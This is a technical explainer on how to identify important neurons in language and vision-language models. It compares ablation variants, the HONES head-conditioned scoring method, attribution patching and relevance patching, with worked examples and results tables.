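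These units are probably coordinates of the vector that a feed-forward layer adds to the stream, not feed-forward neurons in the usual sense, because Qin and colleagues locate nearly all of them in the down-projection and test the two preceding projections separately. Setting one such coordinate to zero removes it from what every neuron in the layer writes, which is a much larger intervention than ablating one neuron.

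The way the units were selected also partly explains why the collapse is so sharp. The search stops at the first set that raises perplexity at least tenfold on a sample text, so the shorter lists it tried must have raised it by less. This doesn't explain why the last unit makes such an enormous difference. Qin and colleagues got the same results at three levels of numerical precision, which rules out rounding errors as the cause. These results don't show whether the model depends on what these units compute on a given text or only on their usual values.

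### Zero, mean and resampled values

To tell these possibilities apart, we can replace the activation with something other than zero. If a neuron's activation is $a$ and we replace it with $a'$, the stream loses

$$(a - a')\,v.$$

Zero ablation removes everything the neuron writes, while mean ablation removes only the part that differs from the neuron's average. Resampling and patching both test whether the difference between the neuron's outputs on two inputs matters, but patching uses a source input chosen to favour a particular answer.

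*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026), a single-author preprint on four small models (0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters), shows how much the choice can matter. It was prompted by a demonstration from the interpretability company Goodfire, in which a model answered "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King* but "Simba" after 18 neurons were removed. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers made little difference. Yavuz asks how many neurons in such a group are necessary and whether other neurons could have the same effect. He selected groups of 12 neurons and measured the effect of removing each of the 4,096 subsets of every group.

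In the first study, Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities, each with two options such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". Yavuz measured the margin, the logit of the correct letter minus that of the other. For each question, he selected six neurons by their measured effects when set to zero, then six more by a gradient estimate. He intervened only at the last token of the prompt.

| What replaces the 12 activations | Reduction in the margin |
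|---|---|
| Zero | 27% |
| Average over other capital questions | about 0% |
| Values from a question with the same correct letter | about 0% |
| Values from a question with the other correct letter | about −1% |
| Zero, for 12 random neurons instead | about 0% |

The zero-ablation result is strong by the usual standards, but replacing the selected neurons' values with their values from other questions worked just as well as keeping the original values. Zeroing random neurons had no effect, while zeroing the selected neurons also had an effect on rephrased questions. On ten new questions, zeroing a group of neurons chosen using the original questions lowered the margin by 24%. The effects of zeroing single neurons added up almost exactly to the effect of zeroing them together, and no pair had an interaction above the threshold.

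This is because the activations varied little from question to question. Their typical size was 2.53, but they typically differed from their average over the other questions by only 0.12. Replacing them with that average changes them only about 5% as much as zero ablation does. If the effect is proportional to the change in activation, the margin should fall by around 1%, close to what Yavuz found.

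The margin falls without these neurons, so the model depends on them for the task. But Yavuz found no evidence that they carry information about any particular capital. The other questions had the same two-option format, so resampling couldn't show whether the neurons help the model handle that format.

The choice of replacement also affects rankings. Gong and colleagues repeated their search for backup heads with four kinds of replacement. The entries below are the percentages of comparisons in which a known backup ranked above another head.

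| Ranking | Zero | Mean | Resampled | Random values with the same mean and spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one head from the intact model | 60% | 75% | 69% | 70% |
| Conditional co-ablation | 94% | 97% | 96% | 96% |

Zero ablation gave the worst result in both rows, though the choice mattered much less for conditional co-ablation.

### Every subset of twelve neurons

Yavuz's second study uses questions that take two steps, or hops, to answer. To answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", the model has to identify Simba and then Scar. Yavuz calls the intermediate answer, Simba, the bridge. He wrote 20 such questions and tested three models on the ones they could solve.

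For each chain, he chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with the ones they had on the first-hop question, here "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" The margin is now the final answer's logit minus the bridge's, and the answer flips when the bridge's logit becomes the higher of the two.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
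| Answer flips with the 12 selected neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Answer flips with 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smallest subset that flips the answer | 1 to 6 neurons | 1 to 8 neurons | 1 to 7 neurons |
| Flipped chains with two separate subsets that each suffice | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

The answer flipped in 28 of 32 cases, and in 26 the generated text also began with the bridge. In the typical case, patching raised the bridge's logit by 4.1 and lowered the answer's by 3.7. Setting a comparable group of neurons to zero lowered the answer's logit by 5.4 and raised the bridge's by only 2.7.

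Information about the bridge explains only part of this shift. Yavuz also patched the same neurons with values from an unrelated two-hop question. This typically removed 85% to 92% of the original margin, roughly half the effect of patching from the matching first-hop question. Much of the flip may come from disturbing the original answer. The effects were still specific to the chain. When he patched one chain's neurons in a second chain, using values from the second chain's own first-hop question, the margin fell by only 9% to 18%.

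The full group was rarely necessary. For the Lion King question, the smallest subset that flipped the answer had four neurons in Qwen, seven in Gemma and eight in Llama. In 17 of the 28 flipped cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip the answer. Yavuz identified these pairs from the logits alone and didn't check the text the model would generate.

Separate subsets were more common when the model was less sure of its answer. They existed in 13 of 15 cases with an original margin below 4, but in only 4 of 13 with a larger one. Yavuz chose this cut-off after seeing some of the results, so it needs testing on new data. The same pattern would appear if the neurons' effects simply added up, because two separate subsets could then each flip the answer only if their combined effect was more than twice the margin, which is easier when the margin is small. Finding two subsets that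 can each flip the answer therefore doesn't prove that one is a backup for the other.

### When single effects add up

The same measurements of 4,096 subsets are the strongest evidence against assuming that neurons usually interact. For each group, Yavuz predicted the effect of every subset by adding the effects of its neurons and multiplying the sum by a constant, the slope. $R^2$ measures how well the predictions fit the measured effects, with 1 for a perfect fit.

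| Study and model | $R^2$ | Slope | Pairs with a clear interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.99 | 1.00 | none |
| Two hops, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.90 | 0.78 | 4 of 726 |
| Two hops, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.89 | 0.80 | 7 of 726 |
| Two hops, Gemma-3-1B | 0.84 | 0.83 | 11 of 660 |

In these groups, measuring the 12 neurons' individual effects would have predicted most of what the 4,096 measurements showed. The slopes below 1 mean that, in the second study, a subset's effect was typically about a fifth smaller than the sum of its members' effects.

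This shortfall could be a sign of redundancy. If neurons can replace each other, removing them together has a larger effect than the sum of their individual effects. But patching in activations that favour a new answer has a smaller joint effect than the sum, because the first neuron patched may already produce most of the change that the second would.

The good fits may not generalise, for two reasons. The second study had measurement noise of up to 0.5 logits, so it could have missed small interactions. More importantly, Yavuz chose neurons by their single effects and gradient estimates. A dormant neuron like C would have scored zero on both, so his groups were unlikely to include the neurons with the strongest interactions. His results suggest that single effects add up well among visibly important neurons, but they don't show whether the same is true of hidden backups.

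### Which test fits which claim

The right test depends on what we want to claim about a neuron or group.

| Claim | Intervention | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The model needs these neurons for the task | Zero and mean ablation | Random neurons from the same layers |
| They carry information specific to this input | Resampling or patching | Values from unrelated inputs of the same form |
| The group is sufficient | Patching the group, or keeping it and ablating the rest | Random groups of the same size |
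| Every member is necessary | Removing each member from the otherwise intact model | Smaller subsets, and other groups that might replace it |
| A neuron has no role | Ablating it alone and together with likely backups | Holding the backups at their original outputs |

Removing random neurons is a weak control on its own, as Yavuz's first study shows, because it can't distinguish a neuron that carries the answer from one that the model always needs. Yavuz recommends adding a control that uses values from other inputs and reporting the original margin, since removing any of many different groups of neurons can easily flip an answer when the margin is small.

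Researchers who want to rank thousands of neurons can't test every subset. Ablating neurons one at a time is a reasonable start if their effects add up. Researchers can check this by ablating random subsets of the top neurons and comparing each result with the sum of the individual effects. To find neurons that single ablations miss, they can remove the top neurons and then rank the rest again. Wang and colleagues test HONES by masking a whole list of neurons at once. This accounts for interactions among the neurons, but it doesn't show what each one contributes.

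## How does scoring neurons through a task's attention heads work, and how well?

HONES gives a neuron a high score if the neuron's direct effect on the correct answer falls when the attention heads that matter for a task stop working normally. It first searches for those heads, then uses them to rank every feed-forward neuron in the model. Both stages need only forward passes, not gradients.

To compare tasks, Wang and colleagues kept the images the same and changed only the instruction. They used 12,000 photographs from COCO, a widely used image collection, each with human annotations for all four tasks.

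| Task | What the model does | Measure of performance |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | answers a short question about the image | accuracy |
| Reading text | transcribes the text inside a blue box | ANLS, the similarity in spelling to the correct text |
| Captioning | describes the image in one sentence | BLEU-4, the overlap in word sequences with five human captions |
| Retrieval | answers "Yes" or "No" to whether a caption fits the image | NDCG@5, which is high if the right caption ranks near the top |

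In retrieval, the model judges 50 captions for each image, and the probability of "Yes" determines their order. The 49 wrong captions resemble the right one in meaning.

Wang and colleagues used 7,000 images to find heads and neurons and 3,000 to test the results. They kept the other 2,000 for a separate experiment on scaling the selected neurons.

### From heads to a list of neurons

The search for heads disturbs every head in turn. In a layer with $H$ heads, it replaces the output of head $h$ with the average output of the others:

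$$\tilde{o}_h = \frac{1}{H-1} \sum_{h' \neq h} o_{h'} .$$

Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025), in *V-SEAM*, had introduced this replacement to remove one head's contribution while preserving the overall structure of the layer. They ranked heads by how much the replacement changed the probability of a one-token answer. HONES instead uses the task's own performance measure $P$, so the same procedure works for captions and rankings:

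$$S(h) = \text{average over examples of } \big[ P(\text{intact model}) - P(\text{head } h \text{ disturbed}) \big].$$

This is a coarser measure than probability. In question answering, for instance, a disturbance has no effect on $S(h)$ unless the model's answer changes.

To decide how many heads to keep, Wang and colleagues masked between 5 and 50 of the top heads and looked for the point where masking more did little further damage. Depending on the task, this point came at 26 to 30 heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B and at 23 to 25 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and they settled on 30 and 25 respectively. LLaVA's language model has the same layout as Llama-7B, for which Yu and Ananiadou list 32 layers of 32 heads each, so HONES keeps about 3% of LLaVA's 1,024 heads. Wang and colleagues don't report how the list of neurons changes with the number of heads kept.

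HONES then runs each example once through the intact model and once for each selected head with that head disturbed. In every run, it takes each neuron's activation $a$ at the last input token and computes the direct vocabulary projection onto the answer's target vector $u_y$:

$$c = a\,(v \cdot u_y).$$

For captions, the target vector gives more weight to rare tokens. The weight is $\log\frac{N+1}{n+1} + 1$, where $n$ is the number of examples, out of $N$, whose reference captions contain the token. With 7,000 examples, the weight is 1 for a token found in all of them and about 9 for a token found in only one.

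If $c^{(h)}$ is the neuron's contribution in the run that disturbs head $h$, the drop is

$$d_h = \max\big(0,\; c - c^{(h)}\big).$$

A drop counts only if the disturbance lowers the contribution; otherwise $d_h$ is zero. HONES averages the drops over all examples and then over the selected heads, giving more weight to heads that matter more for the task:

$$I = \sum_h w_h \,\overline{d_h}, \qquad w_h = \frac{S(h)}{\sum_{h'} S(h')} .$$

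Finally, it ranks the neurons of all layers in a single list and keeps the top 1%. In LLaVA, this is about 3,500 of 352,000 neurons.

### The scores of A and B

In the running example, suppose the task has two important heads, both in layers before A and B. The first has a weight of 0.75, and disturbing it cuts A's activation from 2 to 0.4 and B's from 6 to 5.9. The second has a weight of 0.25, and disturbing it changes neither activation.

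| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Activation in the intact model | 2 | 6 |
| Activation with the first head disturbed | 0.4 | 5.9 |
| Output vector along the answer direction, $v \cdot u_y$ | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Direct effect in the intact model | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Direct effect with the first head disturbed | 0.2 | 1.18 |
| Drop | 0.8 | 0.02 |
| Head-conditioned score | 0.6 | 0.015 |

HONES gives neuron A a score 40 times B's. This ranking is correct, because A's total effect is 2.0 and B's is 0.3. Direct logit attribution and the other isolated scores computed earlier rank B first.

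The ranking is correct here partly by luck, because the score doesn't include the later head that raises A's total effect or the later neuron that lowers B's. If the first head instead cut B's activation from 6 to 1.2 and A's from 2 to 1.9, B would score 0.72 and A about 0.04. B would then rank first, although both total effects in the intact model would be unchanged.

### Why the score covers only one side of the pathway

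The limits described here and in the next two parts follow from the formulas. Wang and colleagues do not derive or test them.

Disturbing a head cannot change a neuron's output vector or the answer's target vector, so the change in contribution is

$$c - c^{(h)} = \big(a - a^{(h)}\big)\,(v \cdot u_y).$$

For a given answer, the second factor is fixed, so all the information about heads comes from the change in the neuron's activation. That change depends only on the neuron's input.

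HONES measures how heads contribute to a neuron's input, but not how later heads carry forward what the neuron writes, although Wang and colleagues use both to justify the method. If a later head stopped attending to A's position, A's total effect would fall from 2.0 to 1.0, but A's score would still be 0.6.

A head can't affect earlier neurons, so a neuron can score only through the selected heads that come before it. Neurons in layers before all the selected heads score exactly zero, however important they are, while those in the last layer can score through every selected head. Late neurons have a further advantage because a disturbance can reach them indirectly, through other heads and neurons that respond to it.

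Neurons in early layers can strongly affect a model's output. Yu and Ananiadou searched the lower layers of Llama-7B for what they call query neurons, which help activate later components. Disabling 1,000 of these, chosen separately for each sentence, lowered the correct token's probability by 95% on average, compared with about 1% for 1,000 random neurons. The sentences tested factual knowledge in a text-only model, so the effect may differ for tasks with images. The number of query neurons that HONES excludes depends on where the earliest selected head is.

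The neurons selected by HONES lie mostly in layers 10 to 20 and above layer 25. Those for retrieval tend to peak in the middle layers, and those for the other three tasks lie deeper. Wang and colleagues suggest that retrieval relies more on matching image and text, and the other tasks on producing an answer. The positions of the important heads could also account for part of the pattern, because neurons can only score through earlier heads. These heads follow a similar order, lying in early to middle layers for retrieval and middle to late layers for reading text and captioning.

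### Noise and neurons that work against the answer

HONES sets each example's negative changes to zero before averaging. Suppose disturbing a head raises a neuron's contribution by 1 on half the examples and lowers it by 1 on the other half. The average change is zero, but the neuron scores 0.5, more than one whose contribution falls by 0.4 every time. If the changes follow a bell curve centred on zero, the score is about 0.4 times their standard deviation, and adding examples doesn't reduce it. The score therefore favours neurons with large, variable activations, so it shares some of the weakness of activation statistics.

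Clipping each example separately helps because a head may raise a neuron's contribution on some inputs and lower it on others, and averaging first would hide a neuron that matters a great deal for half the examples. One could correct for noise by subtracting the score the same neuron gets when unimportant heads in the same layers are disturbed.

The formula can also select neurons that lower the answer's score. Suppose a neuron's output vector has a dot product of −0.5 with the target vector, and disturbing a head raises the neuron's activation from 1 to 3. Its contribution falls from −0.5 to −1.5, a drop of 1.0, which is larger than A's drop of 0.8. Yet masking the neuron in the intact model would raise the answer's score, if nothing else changed, because it would remove a negative contribution. Wang and colleagues criticise activation rankings for picking up inhibitory neurons, but their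 own score does not exclude them. Counting a drop only when $c$ is positive in the intact model would remove these cases.

### What replaces a head's output

HONES replaces a disturbed head's output with the average of the other heads' outputs, which is less neutral than it sounds. V-SEAM defines a head's output as a short vector, which the model converts into an addition to the residual stream using a matrix specific to that head. A coordinate in one head's vector therefore has no particular connection to the same coordinate in another's, and passing the averaged vector through the disturbed head's matrix does not give the average of what the other heads write to the residual stream.

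One could change a head's internal coordinates and adjust its matrices so that the model's behaviour stayed exactly the same. The replacement would then write something different, and both $S(h)$ and the neuron scores could change.

Replacing a head's output with the average of the other heads' outputs may have nearly the same effect as setting it to zero. If the outputs of LLaVA's 31 other heads are equally long and point in unrelated directions, their average is only about 18% as long as a single output. Wang and colleagues argue that their replacement keeps the model closer to its normal states than zeroing does. The head's own average output over other inputs would be a more natural choice, but their controls include neither this nor zeroing.

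HONES also disturbs the heads one at a time, but other heads can compensate for a loss, as happens with the name-mover heads in GPT-2 small. If two heads carry the same information to a neuron and either is enough, both may rank low in the search.

### Damage from masking the selected neurons

Wang and colleagues tested each list by masking its neurons and running the model on the 3,000 test images. The table shows performance before and after masking the top 1% of neurons selected by HONES.

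| Task | LLaVA intact | LLaVA masked | Qwen intact | Qwen masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, accuracy | 65.2% | 47.4% | 67.5% | 42.9% |
| Reading text, ANLS | 0.576 | 0.467 | 0.658 | 0.520 |
| Captioning, BLEU-4 | 0.129 | 0.103 | 0.224 | 0.168 |
| Retrieval, NDCG@5 | 0.933 | 0.864 | 0.946 | 0.896 |

Relative to the intact model, the drops in LLaVA are 27.30%, 19.00%, 19.80% and 7.43%. In Qwen they are 36.50%, 21.00%, 24.80% and 5.35%.

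The target vector may partly explain the small drops in retrieval. The answer in retrieval is "Yes" or "No", so HONES gives high scores to neurons that push the output towards one of these words. But a neuron that raises the score of "Yes" equally for all 50 captions hardly changes their order, so masking it would do little damage to retrieval despite its high HONES score.

The most informative comparisons are with altered versions of HONES. One leaves out the heads, another disturbs randomly chosen heads, and a third injects random Gaussian noise instead of using the head replacement.

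| Neurons masked | Average drop, LLaVA | Average drop, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| HONES | 18.38% | 21.91% |
| HONES with random heads | 6.88% | 11.56% |
| HONES without heads | 5.33% | 8.21% |
| HONES with Gaussian noise | 4.63% | 6.95% |
| Random neurons | 1.21% | 1.97% |

Using the important heads adds about 13 percentage points to the average drop in LLaVA and 14 in Qwen. Random heads provide 12% of this gain in LLaVA and 24% in Qwen, so most of the gain depends on which heads are disturbed. The smaller gain from random heads is also evidence that noise from clipping doesn't dominate the ranking, since disturbing random heads should produce similar noise.

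HONES's advantage over the random-head version varies in size. In Qwen, HONES caused a drop of 24.80% in captioning, compared with 18.00% for the random-head version, and 5.35% in retrieval, compared with 3.75%.

Differences in depth could explain part of the gap. The important heads cluster in the middle layers, whereas heads drawn at random from the whole model would often be too late to affect most neurons. A stricter control would draw random heads from the same layers as the important ones. The random neurons also come from all layers, whereas HONES selects mostly from the middle and deep layers. Masking random neurons from the same layers as the HONES neurons would show how much of the damage comes from depth alone.

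The masking test doesn't show that the selected neurons matter for the reason assumed in HONES. Masking removes a neuron's effects through all pathways, including later heads that the score leaves out. The definition of masking also doesn't limit it to the last input token, the only position where HONES scores neurons. Some of the damage may come from removing what the same neurons write at image tokens, at earlier words in the question, or while the model generates the rest of its answer.

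### Comparison with other rankings

Across all four tasks, Wang and colleagues compare HONES with three rankings based on activation statistics. The best of the three, mean activation, caused an average drop of 8.89% in LLaVA and 12.02% in Qwen. But HONES should be better at finding neurons that matter for the correct answers because, unlike the activation statistics, it uses those answers to choose and weight the heads and to build the target vector.

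The entropy baseline is also a poor stand-in for *MMNeuron* (2024), to which Wang and colleagues attribute it. *MMNeuron* measures how evenly a neuron's activity spreads over several domains and selects the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, which are active mainly in one or two domains. The HONES baseline instead selects the neurons with the highest entropy within a single task, so its weak results are little evidence of how well the original method works.

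The duplicated reading-text figures for the three activation rankings don't affect the overall comparison much. Without that task, the average drop for the mean-activation ranking is 6.7% in LLaVA and 10.9% in Qwen, compared with 18.2% and 22.2% for HONES.

The paper also reports the same four drops, to two decimal places, for HONES in Qwen and for masking smaller groups of shared neurons on other datasets, so one of the two sets of figures is probably wrong. The error is more likely in the figures for the other datasets, because the scores before and after masking agree with the main results.

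The comparison on question answering is fairer because the rival methods there also use the correct answers. Wang and colleagues chose this task because it has a clearly defined target token, which these methods need. They also timed HONES and its two strongest rivals on a Tesla V100 graphics processor.

| Method | Drop, LLaVA | Drop, Qwen | Seconds per example, LLaVA | Seconds per example, Qwen |
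|---|---|---|---|---|
| HONES | 27.30% | 36.50% | 8.30 | 10.15 |
| QRNCA | 20.80% | 24.50% | 46.50 | 53.80 |
| Group Patching | 18.00% | 20.05% | 82.40 | 106.20 |
| Rise in log-probability | 16.50% | 19.40% | not given | not given |
| Direct logit attribution | 7.40% | 9.80% | not given | not given |

Group Patching patches the activations of several neurons at a time. Yu and Ananiadou's score is the rise in log-probability. Direct logit attribution does about as well as HONES without heads, which caused drops of 10.20% and 11.00% on this task. We would expect this because both scores are based on a neuron's direct effect in the intact model.

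The lead over QRNCA amounts to about 4 percentage points of accuracy in LLaVA and 8 in Qwen. With 3,000 test questions, sampling variation should shift an accuracy score by only about 1 point, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain the lead. Repeating the selection with different discovery images would show how much the lists of neurons vary, but Wang and colleagues don't report this for the masking results.

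It is less clear that the rival methods were tested on what they do best. QRNCA, introduced in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts* (2024), turns a question into a multiple-choice one and calculates how much each neuron contributes to the correct option. It does this by integrating gradients, according to *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs* (2025). It then lowers the scores of neurons that come up for many different questions and discards the most common ones. These two steps help find neurons specific to one question, but to damage question answering as a whole, one would want to mask neurons that serve many questions. If Wang and colleagues kept these two steps, they put QRNCA at a disadvantage.

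Yu and Ananiadou's score has a similar problem because it ranks neurons for one sentence at a time. In their test on Llama-7B, disabling ten feed-forward neurons per sentence lowered the correct token's average probability from 21.5% to 9.2%. But the highest-ranked neurons differed from sentence to sentence. Even among sentences about the same type of fact, such as capital cities, only about 42 neurons (14% of 300) were in the top 300 for more than half the sentences. A single list for thousands of varied questions will therefore omit many of the neurons that matter for each one.

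Rankings that use answers do not always beat rankings that ignore them. In Qwen, choosing neurons by mean activation did more damage to question answering than choosing them by Group Patching or the rise in log-probability, but this was not true in LLaVA.

HONES also came first on all four tasks in LLaVA-1.5-13B, a larger model from the same family.

| Ranking | Question answering | Reading text | Captioning | Retrieval | Average |
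|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HONES | 24.15% | 21.30% | 26.00% | 5.80% | 19.31% |
| Mean activation | 5.35% | 16.25% | 13.40% | 1.65% | 9.16% |
| HONES with random heads | 13.25% | 7.60% | 11.40% | 1.60% | 8.46% |
| Random neurons | 0.95% | 1.80% | 2.05% | 0.15% | 1.24% |

These results suggest that choosing the right heads helps at more than one model size. They don't include HONES without heads or any of the competing methods that use correct answers, so they don't show whether HONES still outperforms QRNCA in the larger model.

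### The cost of finding the heads

According to the timings, HONES is more than five times as fast as QRNCA and about ten times as fast as Group Patching. These timings probably don't include the search for important heads.

Once the 30 heads in LLaVA are known, HONES needs 31 forward passes per example: one for the intact model and one for each head. At 8.30 seconds in total, each pass takes about 0.27 seconds, which is plausible for a model of this size on the hardware used. If the 8.30 seconds also covered separate tests of all 1,024 heads, each pass would take less than a hundredth of a second.

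At 0.27 seconds per pass, testing every head would take more than four and a half minutes per example. The formula for $S(h)$ implies doing this for all 7,000 discovery examples, which would take roughly three weeks per task on one processor. Reusing results from the layers before the disturbed head would shorten that time, while generating whole captions would lengthen it because each caption takes many passes. Using fewer examples would also save time but make the ranking of heads noisier.

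The search has to be done only once for each model and task, so the time it takes matters less to someone who already has a reliable list of heads. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the full procedure needs many forward passes and could require a lot of compute for larger models or datasets. HONES ranks neurons quickly, but the published timings do not show that it is faster from start to finish.

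### Evidence from outside the study

Wang and colleagues published the study in the Findings of ACL 2026, a peer-reviewed collection from a leading language technology conference, and released code for finding heads and for ranking and masking neurons. No independent group appears to have published a replication by October 2026, so all the direct evidence for HONES comes from its developers and covers three models from two families.

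*MWOP* (2026) indirectly supports the idea that a neuron's importance depends on attention. It describes a method that shrinks vision-language models by removing parts of them, and that ranks feed-forward neurons by a gradient-based estimate of importance. In one experiment on LLaVA-OneVision-7B, the researchers computed this ranking once on the original model and once after masking part of the attention within and between image and text. They then applied the same attention masks in both cases, removed the neurons each ranking identified as unimportant for images, and briefly retrained the model.

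With 40% of these neurons removed, the model that used the new ranking kept 100.0% of the original performance on the overall measure, compared with 94.1% for the model that used the old ranking. So changing attention changed the neurons' order of importance enough to affect performance. But the masks stayed in place, so the experiment shows which neurons are useful to a model with reduced attention, while HONES disturbs heads temporarily to find the neurons that matter in the intact model.

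A test on text-only models gives a rough idea of how much damage masking well-chosen neurons might do. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) reports that zeroing the 0.5% of neurons with the highest attribution scores reduced accuracy on legal tasks to nearly zero, while zeroing the same number of random neurons barely changed it. In LLaVA, masking 1% of neurons, selected by HONES, left question-answering accuracy at 73% of its original level.

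The models, tasks and rankings differ too much for this comparison to show that HONES is worse. A collapse to nearly zero can also mean that a model has lost some general ability, such as following the required answer format. Still, the comparison shows that even if a list of neurons does more damage than lists from a few other rankings, it may not contain most of the neurons a task needs.

More than one list of neurons may also cause great damage when masked. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar and colleagues, 2026) tested methods for selecting neurons by intervening on language models' tendency to refuse requests. It found that different methods could produce refusals by editing largely separate sets of rows in the models' weight matrices. It also found that checking whether a method gives stable rankings can miss failures that direct interventions reveal. A replication of HONES would therefore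 need to repeat the masking test, because selecting the same neurons again would not show that they matter.

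## What other methods trace a neuron's pathways?

HONES uses the heads that feed a neuron but leaves out the components that read what the neuron writes. Other methods include those components, or trace connections from one neuron to another. Patching would give exact answers, but it needs a separate run for each neuron at each token position. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion such combinations for a 1,024-token prompt in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. Faster methods simplify the network by holding parts of it fixed, and the pathways they miss depend on which parts they hold fixed.

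### Activation times gradient

The gradient of the answer's logit with respect to a neuron's activation is the rate at which the logit changes when the activation changes slightly. Attribution patching multiplies this rate by the full change in activation that patching would make:

$$\widehat{\text{TE}}_t = (a - a')\,\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial a}.$$

Here $a$ is the neuron's activation on the original input, and $a'$ is its activation on a second input with a different answer. Two forward passes give the activations, and one backward pass gives the gradients for every neuron at every position. If we set $a'$ to zero, the estimate becomes activation times gradient and needs no second input.

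The gradient adds up the neuron's effects on the answer along all pathways, direct and indirect. With the normalisation factor $s$ fixed, it equals $u_t \cdot (v + Pv)/s$. For neuron A, the direct path adds 0.5 to the logit per unit of activation and the later head adds another 0.5. Multiplying the sum by A's activation of 2 gives 2.0. For B, the direct path adds 0.2 per unit and the later neuron subtracts 0.15, which leaves 0.05 per unit, or 0.3 at B's activation of 6. Both estimates match the true total effects.

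Kramár and colleagues compared attribution patching with several other shortcuts, such as patching random subsets or fixed blocks of components, in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Attribution patching found the most important components with the least compute. It was only somewhat less effective when the two inputs were unrelated fragments of text.

### Effects that gradients miss

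A gradient describes the effect of small changes, but patching and ablation often make large ones. A small drop in neuron A's activation does not activate its dormant backup, neuron C, so the gradient-based estimate of A's effect stays at 2.0. Removing A does activate C, so the logit falls by only 0.2.

The same thing can happen in attention. Suppose a head chooses between two tokens, and the first gets 99.8% of the attention because its score is 6 points higher. If patching lowers that lead by 8 points, the first token's share falls to 12%. The gradient predicts a fall of only 2 percentage points, because the curve is almost flat at the starting point. Kramár and colleagues call this saturation. They recompute the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key and use gradients only from there on. The correction applies to query and key vectors, so it does not help with an earlier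 neuron whose write shifts a later key.

Gradient estimates can also make a neuron's total effect look negligible when its direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, and a smaller error is enough to do this when the cancellation is closer. B has a direct effect of 1.2 and an indirect effect of −0.9, which total 0.3. If the later neuron had a more curved activation function and the gradient overstated its contribution by 30%, the estimated indirect effect would be −1.17 and B's estimated total would be only 0.03.

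To reduce this risk, Kramár and colleagues use GradDrop. It repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer's output each time, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. B would get an estimate of 1.2 whenever GradDrop blocked the later neuron's layer, so B would no longer look unimportant. But GradDrop can overrate a neuron whose effects really do cancel.

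They tested GradDrop on neurons in Pythia-12B with the prompt "City: Barcelona, Country:", replacing activations with those from a prompt about Beijing. For the three most serious omissions that GradDrop corrected, the direct effect was 12.2, 5.35 and 0 times the total effect. The median ratio among components with any direct effect was 0.77. The first two ratios are what we would expect from cancellation. The third neuron has no direct effect, so any cancellation must be between indirect pathways.

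Cancellation tends to depend on the prompt, and GradDrop helped less when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many prompts. GradDrop also needs one backward pass per layer. Instead of averaging the estimates from these passes, one could subtract each from the full estimate, which gives the estimated effect that passes through the blocked layer.

Kramár and colleagues recommend patching the top-ranked components. They also patch random subsets of the remaining components to calculate an upper limit on the effects the ranking could have missed.

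### Relevance patching

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the structure of attribution patching and changes only the backward pass. There it treats certain quantities as constants, which makes the network linear for the given input. Its rules for doing this come from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that distributes a network's output over its components in a way meant to keep the total the same from layer to layer.

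| Operation | Treatment in the backward pass | What the score can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | holds the scale factor fixed | neurons that work by lengthening the stream vector |
| Attention | holds the attention weights fixed | neurons that change where a head attends |
| Activation function, $x\,\sigma(x)$ | holds the factor $\sigma(x)$ fixed | later neurons that would switch on or off |
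| Product in a gated neuron | gives each factor half the gradient | how the output depends on each factor separately |

The halving prevents double counting. If a gated neuron has a gate reading of 2 and a linear reading of 3, Swish(2) is about 1.76 and the activation is about 5.3. With $\sigma(2)$ held fixed, multiplying either reading by its gradient gives the full 5.3, so together they would count the activation twice. Halving the gradients gives each reading about 2.6, and the two shares sum to the activation. Ordinary gradients would assign about 6.5 to the gate reading and 5.3 to the linear one.

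An ordinary gradient uses the slope of the tangent to the activation function, which can be flat or steep at a given point. Fixing $\sigma(x)$ also replaces this slope with that of the straight line from the origin to the neuron's current value, which better approximates the effect of removing a large part of the input.

Because relevance patching holds attention weights fixed, it can trace a neuron's write through what a head copies but not through the head's queries and keys. It therefore gives a score of zero to a neuron whose only role is to switch a head off by moving its attention to the first token. Attribution patching would register at least some of this effect, unless the attention was saturated.

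Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with true patching on 100 pairs of prompts about who receives an object, like the name-mover example with "Mary". For the outputs of whole feed-forward layers in GPT-2 Large, attribution patching had a correlation of 0.006 with the true effects, while relevance patching had a correlation of 0.956. Relevance patching also did better in the seven other models tested, the largest of which had 7 billion parameters.

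The correlation of 0.006 is consistent with the good results of Kramár and colleagues, who scored single neurons and parts of single heads. Patching a whole layer is a much larger change, so a tangent approximates its effect less accurately. The correlation is therefore weak evidence about how well ordinary gradients rank neurons.

### Two hundred neurons for verb agreement

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied relevance patching to individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. They used four verb agreement tasks, from "The parents are" to sentences with another noun between subject and verb, such as "The secretaries near the cars have". For each task, they ranked neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and tested the selected neurons on 40 other pairs.

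They measured success by the gap $m$ between the logits of the right and wrong verb. For a circuit $C$ (a selected set of neurons), let $m(C)$ be the gap when only those neurons keep their activations and all others take their average values. Let $m(\varnothing)$ be the gap when every neuron takes its average value, and $m(M)$ the gap in the intact model. Then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

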